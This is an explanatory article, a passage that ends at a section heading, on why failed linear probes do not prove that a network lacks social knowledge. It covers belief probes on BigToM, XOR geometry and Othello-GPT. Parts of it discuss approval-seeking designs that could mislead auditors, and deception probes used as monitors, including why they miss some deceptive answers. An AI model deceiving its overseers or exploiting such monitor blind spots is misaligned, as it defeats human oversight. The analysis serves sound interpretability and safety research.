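# How probes miss social knowledge in neural networks

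## What a failed probe says about social knowledge

A neural network such as a large language model works on long lists of numbers whose meaning nobody has fixed in advance. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers to test whether they carry a piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a character in a story is mistaken. When the probe predicts the property well on new examples, researchers tend to conclude that the network represents it. It is much less reliable to conclude that the network does not represent a property because a probe did no better than guessing.

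Social knowledge is information in a network about people and their beliefs, goals, emotions, traits or deceptions. It is useful to language models because they are trained to predict the next word, and what a character does next depends on what she believes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) similarly argue that a system trained only to predict may still track the truth because doing so helps it predict, but whether it does has to be measured.

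### Activations, sites and the linear probe

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer does two things. Its attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector at that token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the update at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

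h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention step. Because each layer only adds, the stream at layer 20 equals the original token vector plus everything that twenty layers have written.

An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer and one token. A site is where a researcher reads the activation, specified by the layer, the token position, and the component, which may be the residual stream or a single attention head. The residual stream holds the sum of many contributions, while a head's activation holds only that head's contribution. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an activation in the middle of a story cannot reflect later sentences.

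The simplest probe is linear. It gives each coordinate of the activation h a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the vector of weights and b is an offset. The prediction flips from "no" to "yes" where w·h + b crosses zero, so the boundary between the two answers is flat. An expressive probe can compute more than a weighted sum, so its boundary can curve. To train the probe, a researcher runs the network on examples with known labels, stores the activations from one site, and adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns less probability to the right label. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training.

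Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, likened such probes to thermometers that one can place at many points in a network. They also note that fitting one is a convex problem, so the training cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. Given enough data, then, a failed linear probe means that no flat boundary separates the examples well at that site. That is still a long way from saying that the information is missing, and their own measurements show how long. They placed probes along ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. After the first block of layers the probe named the wrong category 94% of the time, and after the last block 31%. Yet the last block cannot contain more information about the photograph than the first, because it computes everything from what the first block passes on. What improves with depth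 is the form of the information. (To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio also condensed each channel of the image into one number, which throws some information away. So the early failures had at least two causes, and neither was that the network had nothing to go on.)

### Why anyone would want to show an absence

Most researchers who use probes hope to find something, but one line of thought in AI safety needs them to find nothing. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant urge researchers to put more work into advanced AI that does without models of human preferences, approval or thinking. Their main argument concerns audits. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network for a city, and the people who inspect the design like it. If the system knows little about people, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If the system has a detailed model of what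 people approve of, it may have designed the network to win approval at the expense of good transit, so the inspectors' approval is weaker evidence.

Their second argument is that any first attempt at a powerful system may contain bugs, and a faulty system is closer to manipulating people if it has an accurate model of human psychology. They add that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might matter morally, and that a system that predicts agents may come to contain agents, though they think this last effect is small.

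The objections are serious, and Kumar and Garrabrant raise several themselves. It is hard to specify a useful task without drawing on what people want, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who designed them. A system that humans oversee closely also has reason to learn about its overseers. A reader might doubt that the programme will succeed and still want to know how anyone could check whether it had.

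Probes can be used for that check. Under one proposal, STEM AI, developers would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools for inspecting its internals to confirm that its computations concern only those subjects. Suppose the developers train probes for human beliefs and emotions, get results at chance, and declare the system free of human models. If the system had that knowledge all along, their later audits are less independent than they think, and they have stopped looking for it. This is hardly a concern for a chatbot trained on the internet, because nobody expects it to be ignorant of people.

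### Noor and the milk

A story from the BigToM benchmark illustrates what a probe for social knowledge would look for. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark to test theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. In the story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version. In the false-belief version she does not, so she still believes the pitcher holds oat milk.

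The stories come from a causal template with slots for the setting, the character's desire, her action, her belief, an event that changes the world, and whether she perceives it. GPT-4 filled each slot with one sentence, and Gandhi and colleagues combined the sentences into 25 conditions for each of 200 templates, for a total of 5,000 test items. In some control conditions, an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play, replaces the event that changes the world. The most important task for probing is "forward belief", which is to infer what the character now believes from what she perceived.

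Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) turned this task into a probing dataset. They paired each story with a statement about the pitcher. Each pair has an oracle label, which records whether the statement is true in the story's world, and a protagonist label, which records whether Noor believes it. They fed the pairs to a language model without any question or instruction and trained linear probes on the attention heads at the last token. Some of the probes did recover the character's belief.

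| Version | Statement: the pitcher contains… | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Noor sees the swap) | almond milk | true | true |
| True belief | oat milk | false | false |
| False belief (Noor does not see it) | almond milk | true | false |
| False belief | oat milk | false | true |

The two labels match in the true-belief rows, so a probe for Noor's belief could score perfectly there by reading only what is in the pitcher. Because the labels differ in the false-belief rows, the same probe would get the protagonist label right only half the time across all four rows, which is no better than chance. A probe that reads only whether Noor saw the swap does no better.

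A few stories in any set built from BigToM may carry a wrong label. When two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 templates, one judged that about 92% followed the intended structure and the other 96%. Even an ideal probe might therefore score slightly below 100%.

### Three senses of "the network knows"

If a probe recovers the protagonist label, the network knows what Noor believes in the weakest sense, which is that a probe can decode the information from its activations. This sense is trivial unless the probe is limited. The text of the story determines what Noor believes, so a powerful enough decoder could work it out from the bare token vectors, before the network has processed them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives an extreme case, in which a large language model learns to write captions from the output of a frozen image network.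 One could regard the language model as a probe, but then much of the knowledge would be the probe's own. "Decodable" therefore means decodable by a stated family of probes.

A stronger sense is that the network uses the information. To test for use, researchers change the activation and watch the output. Herrmann and Levinstein describe such an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who identified a direction in activation space that seemed to stand for truth, pushed activations along it, and checked whether the model's verdicts on statements changed. For Noor, researchers would push the activation from "believes oat" towards "believes almond" and see whether the model's continuation of the story changed to match. The result can be hard to interpret, because what a network should do with a belief depends on what else it is computing. An edit to grammatical number is easier to interpret, since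 "people" takes "are" and a singular noun takes "is".

The third sense is that further training can bring the knowledge out, even though neither the activations nor the behaviour shows it now. In practice, a network can have knowledge in one sense but not another. For example, it may not use information that a probe can decode, or it may use information in a form that a particular probe cannot read. Which sense matters depends on the worry. If the worry is that a transit design already caters to human approval, the relevant sense is use. Someone who fears what a system might become after an update also has to consider further training.

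Herrmann and Levinstein offer a reference point with four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like, each a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: what one decodes should mostly be true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rephrasing.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding should work across subjects.
- Use: the state should help to determine the output, in the way a belief would.

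The tests of accuracy, coherence and uniformity were meant for the network's own beliefs, which are closer to the oracle label than to the protagonist label. For Noor, the accuracy test has to be adapted so that the decoded answer matches what she believes, even when she is wrong. Coherence then requires opposite answers for "the pitcher contains oat milk" and "the pitcher does not contain oat milk", and uniformity requires that a probe fitted on stories about milk also works on a story about a pearl diver and her oyster.

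The criteria are a good checklist for claims that a network represents something, but a poor test of whether it lacks that knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a network might track truth piecemeal, with different encodings for different subjects. Such a network would fail their uniformity criterion, so they would not credit it with a single belief-like representation, even though it would still be tracking the truth.

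### From one failed probe to an absence

Say that a linear probe for the protagonist label, reading the residual stream at the last token of layer 15, scores 50%. To get from there to "the network has no knowledge of what Noor believes", one has to grant all of the following:

1. If the network had the knowledge, these stories would bring it into the activations.
2. It would be present at the site that the researcher read.
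3. It would take a form that this family of probes can pick up.
4. The labels match the distinction that the network makes.
5. The researcher had enough examples to find the boundary, and enough to tell a weak signal from luck.

When a probe succeeds, we don't have to take these assumptions on trust, because the success shows that they held well enough. The positive claim is true if at least one combination of probe family, site, label coding and input reveals the knowledge, so the negative claim is true only if every combination fails. A network with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each, reading a story of 100 tokens, has 102,400 head sites, and each can be tested with different probes and label codings.

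Davies and Khakzar state the assumption behind much of this research in its strong form: a model represents a property if and only if a probe can predict it consistently from the activations. Concluding from a failed probe that a model doesn't represent a property depends on the "only if". With a linear probe, that amounts to assuming that networks encode the property as a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this idea, that directions are the best representation for every concept, from a weak version, that they suit some concepts. They find support for the weak version and substantial evidence that some representations are not linear. They also caution against drawing negative conclusions from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features without using labels. If a sparse autoencoder finds a feature for confessing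 past faults in a retrained model but not in the original, they write, the original may still have representations that could steer it towards confessing.

Invented numbers can illustrate how strongly a failed probe suggests that a network lacks social knowledge. Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of the five premises, treats them as independent, and assumes that the probe misses the knowledge whenever one of them is false. The probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the probe would fail about 41% of the time on a network that has the knowledge. If it fails 95% of the time on a network without the knowledge, a failure multiplies the odds of absence by 0.95/0.41, or about 2.3. Someone who began at even odds would then be about 70% confident that the knowledge is absent. This is evidence, but hardly enough to certify a system. Repeating the probe at twenty more layers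 helps with the second premise but not the other four.

Positive results also need careful checking. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for truth that did impressively well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein report that when they added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes were trained on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences. So one success on one dataset establishes only that the activations carry something correlated with the label. Identifying it requires controls, including a check that the probe has not simply learned the task by itself (its selectivity).

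But we can infer little about the network from the fall in accuracy. Marks and Tegmark later found cases where the direction for truth seems to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Such a network could track truth well in both kinds of statement, and a probe fitted to one kind would still fail on the other.

### Missed knowledge and missed cases

A probe can produce a false negative about the network or about a single input. The first, missed knowledge, happens when the network has the knowledge but the probe doesn't find it. The second, a missed case, happens when a working probe scores a positive example below its threshold. The difference matters most for deception probes, whose label is usually whether the network's own answer is deceptive.

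Suppose such a probe gives five deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and five honest answers the scores 0.6, 0.35, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises these scores as the chance that a random deceptive answer scores above a random honest one. The deceptive answer scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC far below 0.5 doesn't mean the information is missing, because the scores still separate the two groups, but in reverse order.

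The other common summary is recall at a fixed false-positive rate. One sets the threshold so that a stated share of the negatives sets off a false alarm, and then counts the share of positives above it. With a threshold of 0.65 the probe raises no false alarms and catches three deceptive answers out of five, a recall of 60%. Lower the threshold to 0.38 and it catches four, a recall of 80%, at the price of one false alarm among the five honest answers, which is a false-positive rate of 20%. (Five honest answers are far too few to measure a rate of 1%. That takes hundreds.)

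At the stricter threshold, the probe misses the deceptive answers that scored 0.4 and 0.3. These misses are not evidence that the network lacks information about its own deception, because the AUROC of 0.88 indicates that its activations differ between deceptive and honest answers. Moving the threshold changed the recall by twenty points without changing the network. The probe would be missing knowledge if its AUROC were near 0.5 even though the network represented which answers were deceptive.

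People mostly want to use deception probes as monitors, which have to classify individual answers with few false alarms. Recall at a low false-positive rate is the right measure for that job. A recall of 40% means that the probe missed 60% of the deceptive answers, not that the network has 40% of some piece of knowledge.

Even when a deception probe's AUROC is at chance, the network may still represent deception. The researcher may have labeled an exchange as deceptive because the instructions told the network to lie, while the network processed it as fiction. The label would then not match the distinction the network makes. A network deceiving its user also differs from characters or people in a text deceiving each other, so a probe that fails to detect the first doesn't show whether the network, given the text of *Othello*, tracks that Iago is lying.

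## Nonlinear encoding and the choice of labels

A linear probe can fail even when the network has the information, because no flat boundary separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Whether this happens depends on the label as much as on the network. A linear probe may predict two labels almost perfectly but, from the same activations, do no better than guessing on a third label that follows from those two. After such a failure, a researcher can change the probe or the labels, and changing the labels is sometimes enough.

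### Linear decodability

For a given site and collection of inputs, a yes-or-no label is linearly decodable with accuracy a if there are weights w and an offset b for which the sign of w·h + b matches the label on at least a share a of the inputs, where h is the activation vector at the site. Decodability therefore depends on the inputs, and a label can be decodable among stories of one kind but not in a mixture of two kinds. The definition requires only that good weights exist, not that a probe finds them. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of errors, so it can produce less accurate weights than the best available.

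If w·h + b is positive for each of several activations, it is also positive for their average, and the same goes for negative values. So if the average of some positive examples equals the average of some negative ones, any flat boundary misclassifies at least one of these examples.

### Noor's belief as an exclusive-or

Let t = +1 if the statement about the pitcher is true in Noor's story and t = −1 if it is false. Let s = +1 if Noor saw the swap and s = −1 if she did not. She believes the true statement if she saw the swap and the false one if she missed it, so she believes the statement exactly when t·s = +1. Logicians call this pattern an exclusive-or. Changing just one of these facts changes whether she believes the statement, and neither fact alone helps predict whether she does.

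If the network stores the two facts along perpendicular directions u and v, the activation is h = t·u + s·v, and the four kinds of example sit at the corners of a rectangle.

| t | s | Activation | Does Noor believe the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | u + v | yes |
| +1 | −1 | u − v | no |
| −1 | +1 | −u + v | no |
| −1 | −1 | −u − v | yes |

The two "yes" corners lie diagonally opposite each other and average to zero, as do the two "no" corners. Any flat boundary must therefore misclassify at least one corner. The highest possible accuracy is 75%, reached by separating one corner from the other three, for example by answering "yes" only at u + v. Adding noise to the activations doesn't raise this maximum, as long as the noise has the same distribution at every corner.

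Logistic regression does worse still. With equally many examples at each corner, the label is uncorrelated with t and with s, and the cross-entropy is lowest when every weight is zero. The probe then gives each example a probability of 0.5, for a cross-entropy of 0.69. A probe with the score t + s − 1 classifies three of the four corners correctly, with a loss of 0.31 on each, but its loss on the fourth is 3.05, which raises the average to 1.00. Training therefore ends with a probe that does no better than chance, although other weights would reach 75% accuracy.

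A quadratic probe can also use products of coordinates. It can compute (u·h)(v·h), which equals t·s times a positive constant and so has the right sign at all four corners. Lee and Kondor (2026) simulated this case in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, with two ±1 variables embedded at random in a 64-dimensional space. A linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.501, and a quadratic probe reached 1.000.

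The other remedy leaves the probe linear and changes what it has to predict. Give it the joint label, which names one of the four corners, and let it compute one weighted sum per corner. For the corner (t\*, s\*) a suitable sum is

t\*·(u·h)/|u|² + s\*·(v·h)/|v|² = t\*·t + s\*·s

The sum is 2 for the correct corner, 0 for its two neighbours and −2 for the opposite corner, so the correct corner always has the largest sum. The researcher then merges the four classes into two, labelling (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) "Noor believes it" and the other two "she does not".

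| Probe | Accuracy on Noor's belief |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the protagonist label | 50% |
| Best possible flat boundary | 75% |
| Quadratic probe | 100% |
| Four-way linear classifier, classes merged afterwards | 100% |

The merged answer no longer has a flat boundary, because it depends on which of four sums is largest. But the fitting itself was linear throughout, and all that the researcher added was the oracle label, which BigToM supplies anyway. (Whether the probe or the network has then inferred what Noor believes is a separate question, about selectivity.)

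These figures depend on a balanced set of stories. If 70% of the stories were true-belief stories, a probe that read only the contents of the pitcher would score 70% on Noor's belief. If all of them were false-belief stories, the same probe with its sign reversed would score 100%. So a researcher can raise the probe's accuracy by unbalancing the data, even though the probe still reads only the contents of the pitcher.

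It helps to report accuracy separately for true-belief and false-belief stories. A probe for Noor's belief needs a positive weight on t in true-belief stories and a negative one in false-belief stories, but a linear probe has only one weight for t. If the activation holds nothing beyond t·u + s·v and noise, a linear probe must score 50% or less on at least one kind of story. A linear probe that scores clearly above 50% on both has therefore found more than the two separate facts.

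### Belief probes on Mistral-7B

Zhu and colleagues ran their belief probes on the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct. They fitted separate probes to each attention head for the oracle label, the protagonist label, and the four-way joint label. The accuracies below are for the best head in each task, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

| Label | Best head (layer, head) | Accuracy | 95% interval | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Chance |
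|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | (14, 31) | 97.8% | 97.5–98.1 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 50% |
| Protagonist | (10, 16) | 78.3% | 77.4–79.2 | 80.7% | 76.2% | 50% |
| Both, four-way | (12, 27) | 79.0% | 77.6–80.4 | 84.0% | 75.3% | 25% |

Probes could read the oracle label from many heads. For the protagonist label, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, and only a group in the middle layers did clearly better. The main text gives an accuracy of more than 80% for this group, but the best average over the 100 splits was 78.3%. Someone who had tested only a handful of heads, or only the heads that were best for the oracle label, could easily have concluded that Mistral-7B doesn't track what Noor believes.

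The model's answers would have suggested the same. When asked to choose between two options for what the character believes, Mistral-7B was right in only 33% of the false-belief stories. It usually gave the true state of the world, even though probes on some of its heads recovered the character's belief in about three-quarters of false-belief stories.

The ten best protagonist heads, all in layer 10, do not fit the rectangle. Each scores above 70% on both kinds of story. A linear probe given only the two separate facts would score 50% or less on one kind, so these heads must carry some trace of the combination itself. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the ten heads beat 75%, which happens to be the rectangle's ceiling, and all ten did, though by small margins.

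Other heads may be closer to the rectangle. When Zhu and colleagues projected the activations onto two dimensions, they found many heads where a straight line can separate the oracle labels but not the protagonist labels. Such a head might contain no information about whether Noor saw the swap, or it might contain that information in a form that gives the protagonist label only when multiplied by t. A linear probe for s at the same head would distinguish the two cases.

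The four-way results support an inference that Zhu and colleagues do not draw. Whenever the four-way classifier predicts the right corner, it also gets the protagonist label right. At head (12, 27) it predicts the right corner 79.0% of the time, so merging the four classes must give at least 79.0% accuracy on the protagonist label, and more if some of the wrong predictions fall on the opposite corner. Yet this head is not among the ten best for the binary protagonist probe, the tenth of which scored 76.5%. The joint labels therefore gained at least 2.5 points at that head. None of the other nine best four-way heads appears in the binary list either.

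The gap is small. The intervals, 77.6 to 80.4 for the four-way head and 75.6 to 77.3 for the last binary one, are separated by only 0.3 points, and they come from re-splitting one set of stories. Head (12, 27) was also picked as the best of all the heads, which inflates its score, and the best binary head is less than a point behind it. To confirm the effect, one would fit both kinds of probe at every head on the same splits, merge the four-way predictions, and compare the probes on stories from templates that neither had seen.

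A second result in the study is another reason to take the joint labels seriously. Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations of selected heads along directions taken from the probes, then asked the model the belief questions again. They counted how often it answered correctly in the true-belief version of a story, in the false-belief version, and in both.

| Mistral-7B, pushed along | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
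|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (baseline) | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| a random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| the binary protagonist direction | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| the reverse of the binary oracle direction | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| the joint direction "protagonist true, oracle false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The binary protagonist direction had almost no effect. Pushing against the binary oracle direction helped somewhat, and the joint direction, taken from the four-way classifier, nearly doubled the share of story pairs that the model got right. Someone who had tested only the binary protagonist direction might have concluded that the model's representation of the character's belief does not affect its answers. Part of the gain from the joint direction may come from a general bias towards answering that the character is mistaken, which would also explain why accuracy fell on true-belief stories. In a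 second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same treatment raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but the share of pairs with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%.

The joint directions generalize beyond BigToM's wording to ToMi, a benchmark with a different style of story. Largely the same heads did well on both benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.86 between the heads' accuracies. Pushing Mistral-7B along the BigToM directions raised its accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%.

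Zhu and colleagues also tried expressive probes, small MLPs with one hidden layer of 256 units, and found that accuracy rose overall. They conclude that some heads encode beliefs in a more complex form than a linear probe can decode. They show the gains only as heat maps, so it is hard to tell how much the linear probes missed.

### Black and white, mine and yours

The clearest case of labels causing a miss comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a row. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on written records of games to predict a legal next move. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. After it was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move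 only 0.01% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of tiles at every layer, while MLP probes were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. An MLP's greater capacity to learn doesn't fully explain this difference, because on an untrained network the MLP probes were still wrong on at least 25% of tiles, hardly better than linear ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had a nonlinear representation of the board.

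*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but changed the labels, calling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
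| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The linear probe did better with the new labels than the MLP had with the old ones. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, traces this to the network having to predict moves for both colours. If it stores each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, a single rule about trapping the opponent's discs covers every move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) later applied the same relative labels to a newly trained Othello network.

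This is Noor's exclusive-or again. Let c = ±1 be the colour of a disc and m = ±1 the colour of the player about to move. The network stores the product r = c·m, which is +1 if the disc is "mine" (the mover's colour) and −1 if it is not. To recover the colour, a probe has to compute c = r·m, which no weighted sum can do.

The failed linear probe may have reached 75% accuracy without distinguishing the colours at all. By Li and colleagues' figures, about 53% of tiles are empty on average. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score 53% plus half of 47%, or 76.5%. Emptiness was easy to read, since Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty tiles from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step.

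The network also uses the relative representation. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc in the network's internal board by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, and counted how many of its predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' more elaborate editing method, which follows the gradient of an MLP probe, left an average of 0.12. So Li and colleagues were right that the network had a board and that their linear probes couldn't read its colours, but the explanation for the probes' failure changed.

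Noor's story has three yes-or-no labels: whether the statement is true, whether she saw the swap, and whether she believes the statement. Any two determine the third. If a network stores exactly two of the three as directions, a linear probe for the remaining one will fail. In Othello, colour was the label not stored as a direction. A researcher usually can't know in advance which two a network stores, so it is safer to probe for all three, or to use the four-way classifier, which works in every case. But every example then needs two labels, the classifier has four times as many weights to fit, and each additional coding adds another chance of finding a pattern by luck.

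The Othello case suggests that probes may miss social knowledge when their labels identify people by name. A language model that predicts a conversation between Anna and Ben has to produce both people's lines, much as the Othello network has to produce both colours' moves. It may well represent what the current speaker and the listener each know and feel without storing any of this under a name. A probe for "Anna is angry" would then have to combine an emotion with the question of who is speaking, which a weighted sum cannot do in general. The Othello result doesn't show that language models store emotions this way, but it is a good reason to try speaker-and-listener labels before reporting that a model has no information about Anna's mood. Labels that contrast the network's own beliefs with someone else's raise the same problem, because a label such as "the user believes this" may be the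 product of "I believe this" and "the user agrees with me".

### When the network has already done the multiplication

A linear probe can read the product if the network also writes it along a separate direction, so that h = t·u + s·v + ε·t·s·q, where q is a unit vector perpendicular to u and v. The probe's accuracy then depends on the size of this trace, ε, relative to the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, accuracy is 84% when ε equals the noise's standard deviation, but only 54% when ε is a tenth of that, which most researchers would take for chance.

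Networks do seem to leave such traces, though it is less clear how strong they are. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports that linear probes could read exclusive-ors from the activations of Llama-2-13B even when the two features were unrelated, such as whether a statement begins with "Alice" and whether it contains the word "not". If this held generally, the pure rectangle would be rare in language models, and linear probes would miss fewer relations than the geometry suggests.

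But the replications in the comments on the post were weaker. One, using another model, got above 90% on each of two features but at most 75% on their exclusive-or. In another, on the small model Pythia-70m, accuracy on the exclusive-or exceeded 75% only at the last layer, at one point in training. A score of 75% is no evidence of a product direction, because a probe can reach it by separating one of the four combinations of the two features from the other three.

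One commenter suggested that such traces are a side effect of features sharing attention heads. If a head helps to carry two features, it will write each slightly differently when the other is present, and that systematic difference is a small product term. On this account, a linear probe wouldn't necessarily find every relation between two facts, because the strength of the trace would depend on how much of the network the two facts happen to share. The accuracies of the layer-10 heads in Mistral-7B, between 70% and 83% on the two kinds of story, would be consistent with a trace of moderate size, but also with a dedicated mechanism for computing beliefs that works poorly.

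### How much more expressive a probe has to be

If relabelling doesn't help, or labels for the separate facts aren't available, the next thing to change is the probe, and there is a principled reason to go from linear to quadratic. Two networks can behave identically and still have different internal coordinates, and a good family of probes shouldn't find a property in one and miss it in the other. Lee and Kondor prove that if a family of probes has finitely many degrees of freedom and is unchanged by any invertible linear change of coordinates plus a shift, it consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the family of degree one, and quadratic probes come next. The argument is exact only for a network's final layer, and Lee and Kondor expect looser symmetries in the middle layers.

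A polynomial probe of degree two can decode an exclusive-or of two facts, but patterns that involve more facts may need a higher degree. Lee and Kondor built synthetic tasks for each degree N from 2 to 8. Polynomials of degree N − 1 stayed at chance on these tasks, while those of degree N scored at least 98.5%. So when a quadratic probe scores at chance, the network may still encode the information in a more complex way.

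Full quadratic probes are expensive, since a site with 4,096 coordinates gives one about 8.4 million coefficients to fit. A cheaper version multiplies just two weighted sums and adds a linear part:

score = (a·h + c₁)(b·h + c₂) + w·h + b₀

Lee and Kondor compared the two versions on subject–verb agreement, meaning whether a subject and a verb are both singular or both plural. They trained linear probes for simple grammatical properties at each word, then combined their scores. On Pythia-410m, a linear combination reached an AUROC of 0.755, the full quadratic 0.872 and the single product 0.955. The full quadratic fitted its training examples almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. Searching for products in the raw activations did even worse, scoring 20 to 32 points below the single product of probe scores.

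For Noor, this suggests fitting one linear probe for whether the statement is true and another for whether she saw the swap, then multiplying their scores. But the grammatical result shows that this could succeed even if the network never combines the two itself. Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of each pair from different sentences, so the network never processed them together, and the probe must have computed whether they agree.

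A second example from the same paper is closer to conduct. Lee and Kondor call it a "policy mismatch" when a model either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the label is an exclusive-or of harmfulness and refusal. They used one probe for harmfulness and one for refusal. A linear combination of the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, while their product alone reached 0.976. A linear score would get 0.5 on the balanced rectangle, so the real examples must have been far from that pattern. The label describes how a model responded to a request, which is quite different from what it knows about a person. Still, the result suggests that a linear probe on real data may miss part of a relation and look quite successful.

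### Circles and magnitudes

A flat boundary also fails on arrangements other than exclusive-ors. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

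Suppose the seven days sit at equal distances around a circle in a plane. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a linear boundary can only separate an unbroken run of days from the rest. It can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, or Wednesday from all the rest, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. A linear probe that predicts the number of the day, from 1 to 7, explains only about 66% of the variance even without noise, because the number jumps from 7 to 1 between Sunday and Monday. Here too, new labels solve the problem. Two linear probes, one for the cosine of the day's angle and one for the sine, recover the day exactly. If a network arranged emotions in a ring, a linear probe for anger could work well while a probe for a label that combines emotions from opposite sides of the ring failed.

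Researchers still dispute the precise geometry of the weekdays. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines web text that ends in a weekday, where the activation sometimes falls between two days. The study puts each of the seven days after the same preceding words and compares the results, to find out whether such an activation has moved along the ring or the context has merely shifted it. The answer matters much more to someone who wants to read a position between two days as a time between them than it does for a probe that only has to name the day.

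A network can also encode information in the size of an activation. Suppose a property is present when the value along some direction is −1 or +1, and absent when it is −3 or +3. A threshold can classify at most three of these four values correctly, and logistic regression reaches only 50% accuracy. A probe that squares the value classifies all four correctly. These accuracies are the same as for the exclusive-or.

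*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) documents a case of coding by magnitude. The study trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, distinguished positions in the sequence by magnitude, in nested layers like those of an onion, and any single direction cuts across several layers. Networks with 128 units or more learned to give each position its own linear subspace. The nonlinear code therefore appeared where capacity was limited. Large language models have far more coordinates but also far more to store, and it isn't clear which difference matters more for a rarely needed fact about a minor character.

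### Which social properties are at risk

These results suggest where linear probes are more likely to miss social knowledge, but they don't give a general rate. Linear probes tend to detect single properties of a text well. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Lee and Kondor's linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.975 for sentiment and 0.976 for toxicity, so an expressive probe can add very little. Similarly, for the oracle label in Mistral-7B, an MLP could improve on the best linear probe by at most 2.2 points.

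Linear probes can miss relations between features, even when a network encodes each feature linearly. A false belief is a mismatch between a mind and the world, and a lie is, roughly, a mismatch between what a speaker asserts and what he believes. If a network represents what Iago asserts and what he believes as two separate directions, the four combinations form a rectangle with the lies at opposite corners, and a linear probe can't separate them from the honest statements. Much of what people would call social knowledge has this form, including hypocrisy, betrayal and sarcasm. Linear probes' good record on sentiment is therefore no reason to treat their failures on beliefs or lies as evidence that the network lacks the knowledge.

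The mistake would be worse if the aim were to remove the knowledge. A common method, iterative nullspace projection, fits a linear probe, deletes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) recommends this method over deleting a single direction, and notes that it leaves open how to remove a quantity that the network encodes nonlinearly. On the rectangle, the first linear probe for Noor's belief is already at chance, so the procedure would stop before deleting anything, and a quadratic probe would still read her belief with 100% accuracy.

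## Stronger probes and the loss of selectivity

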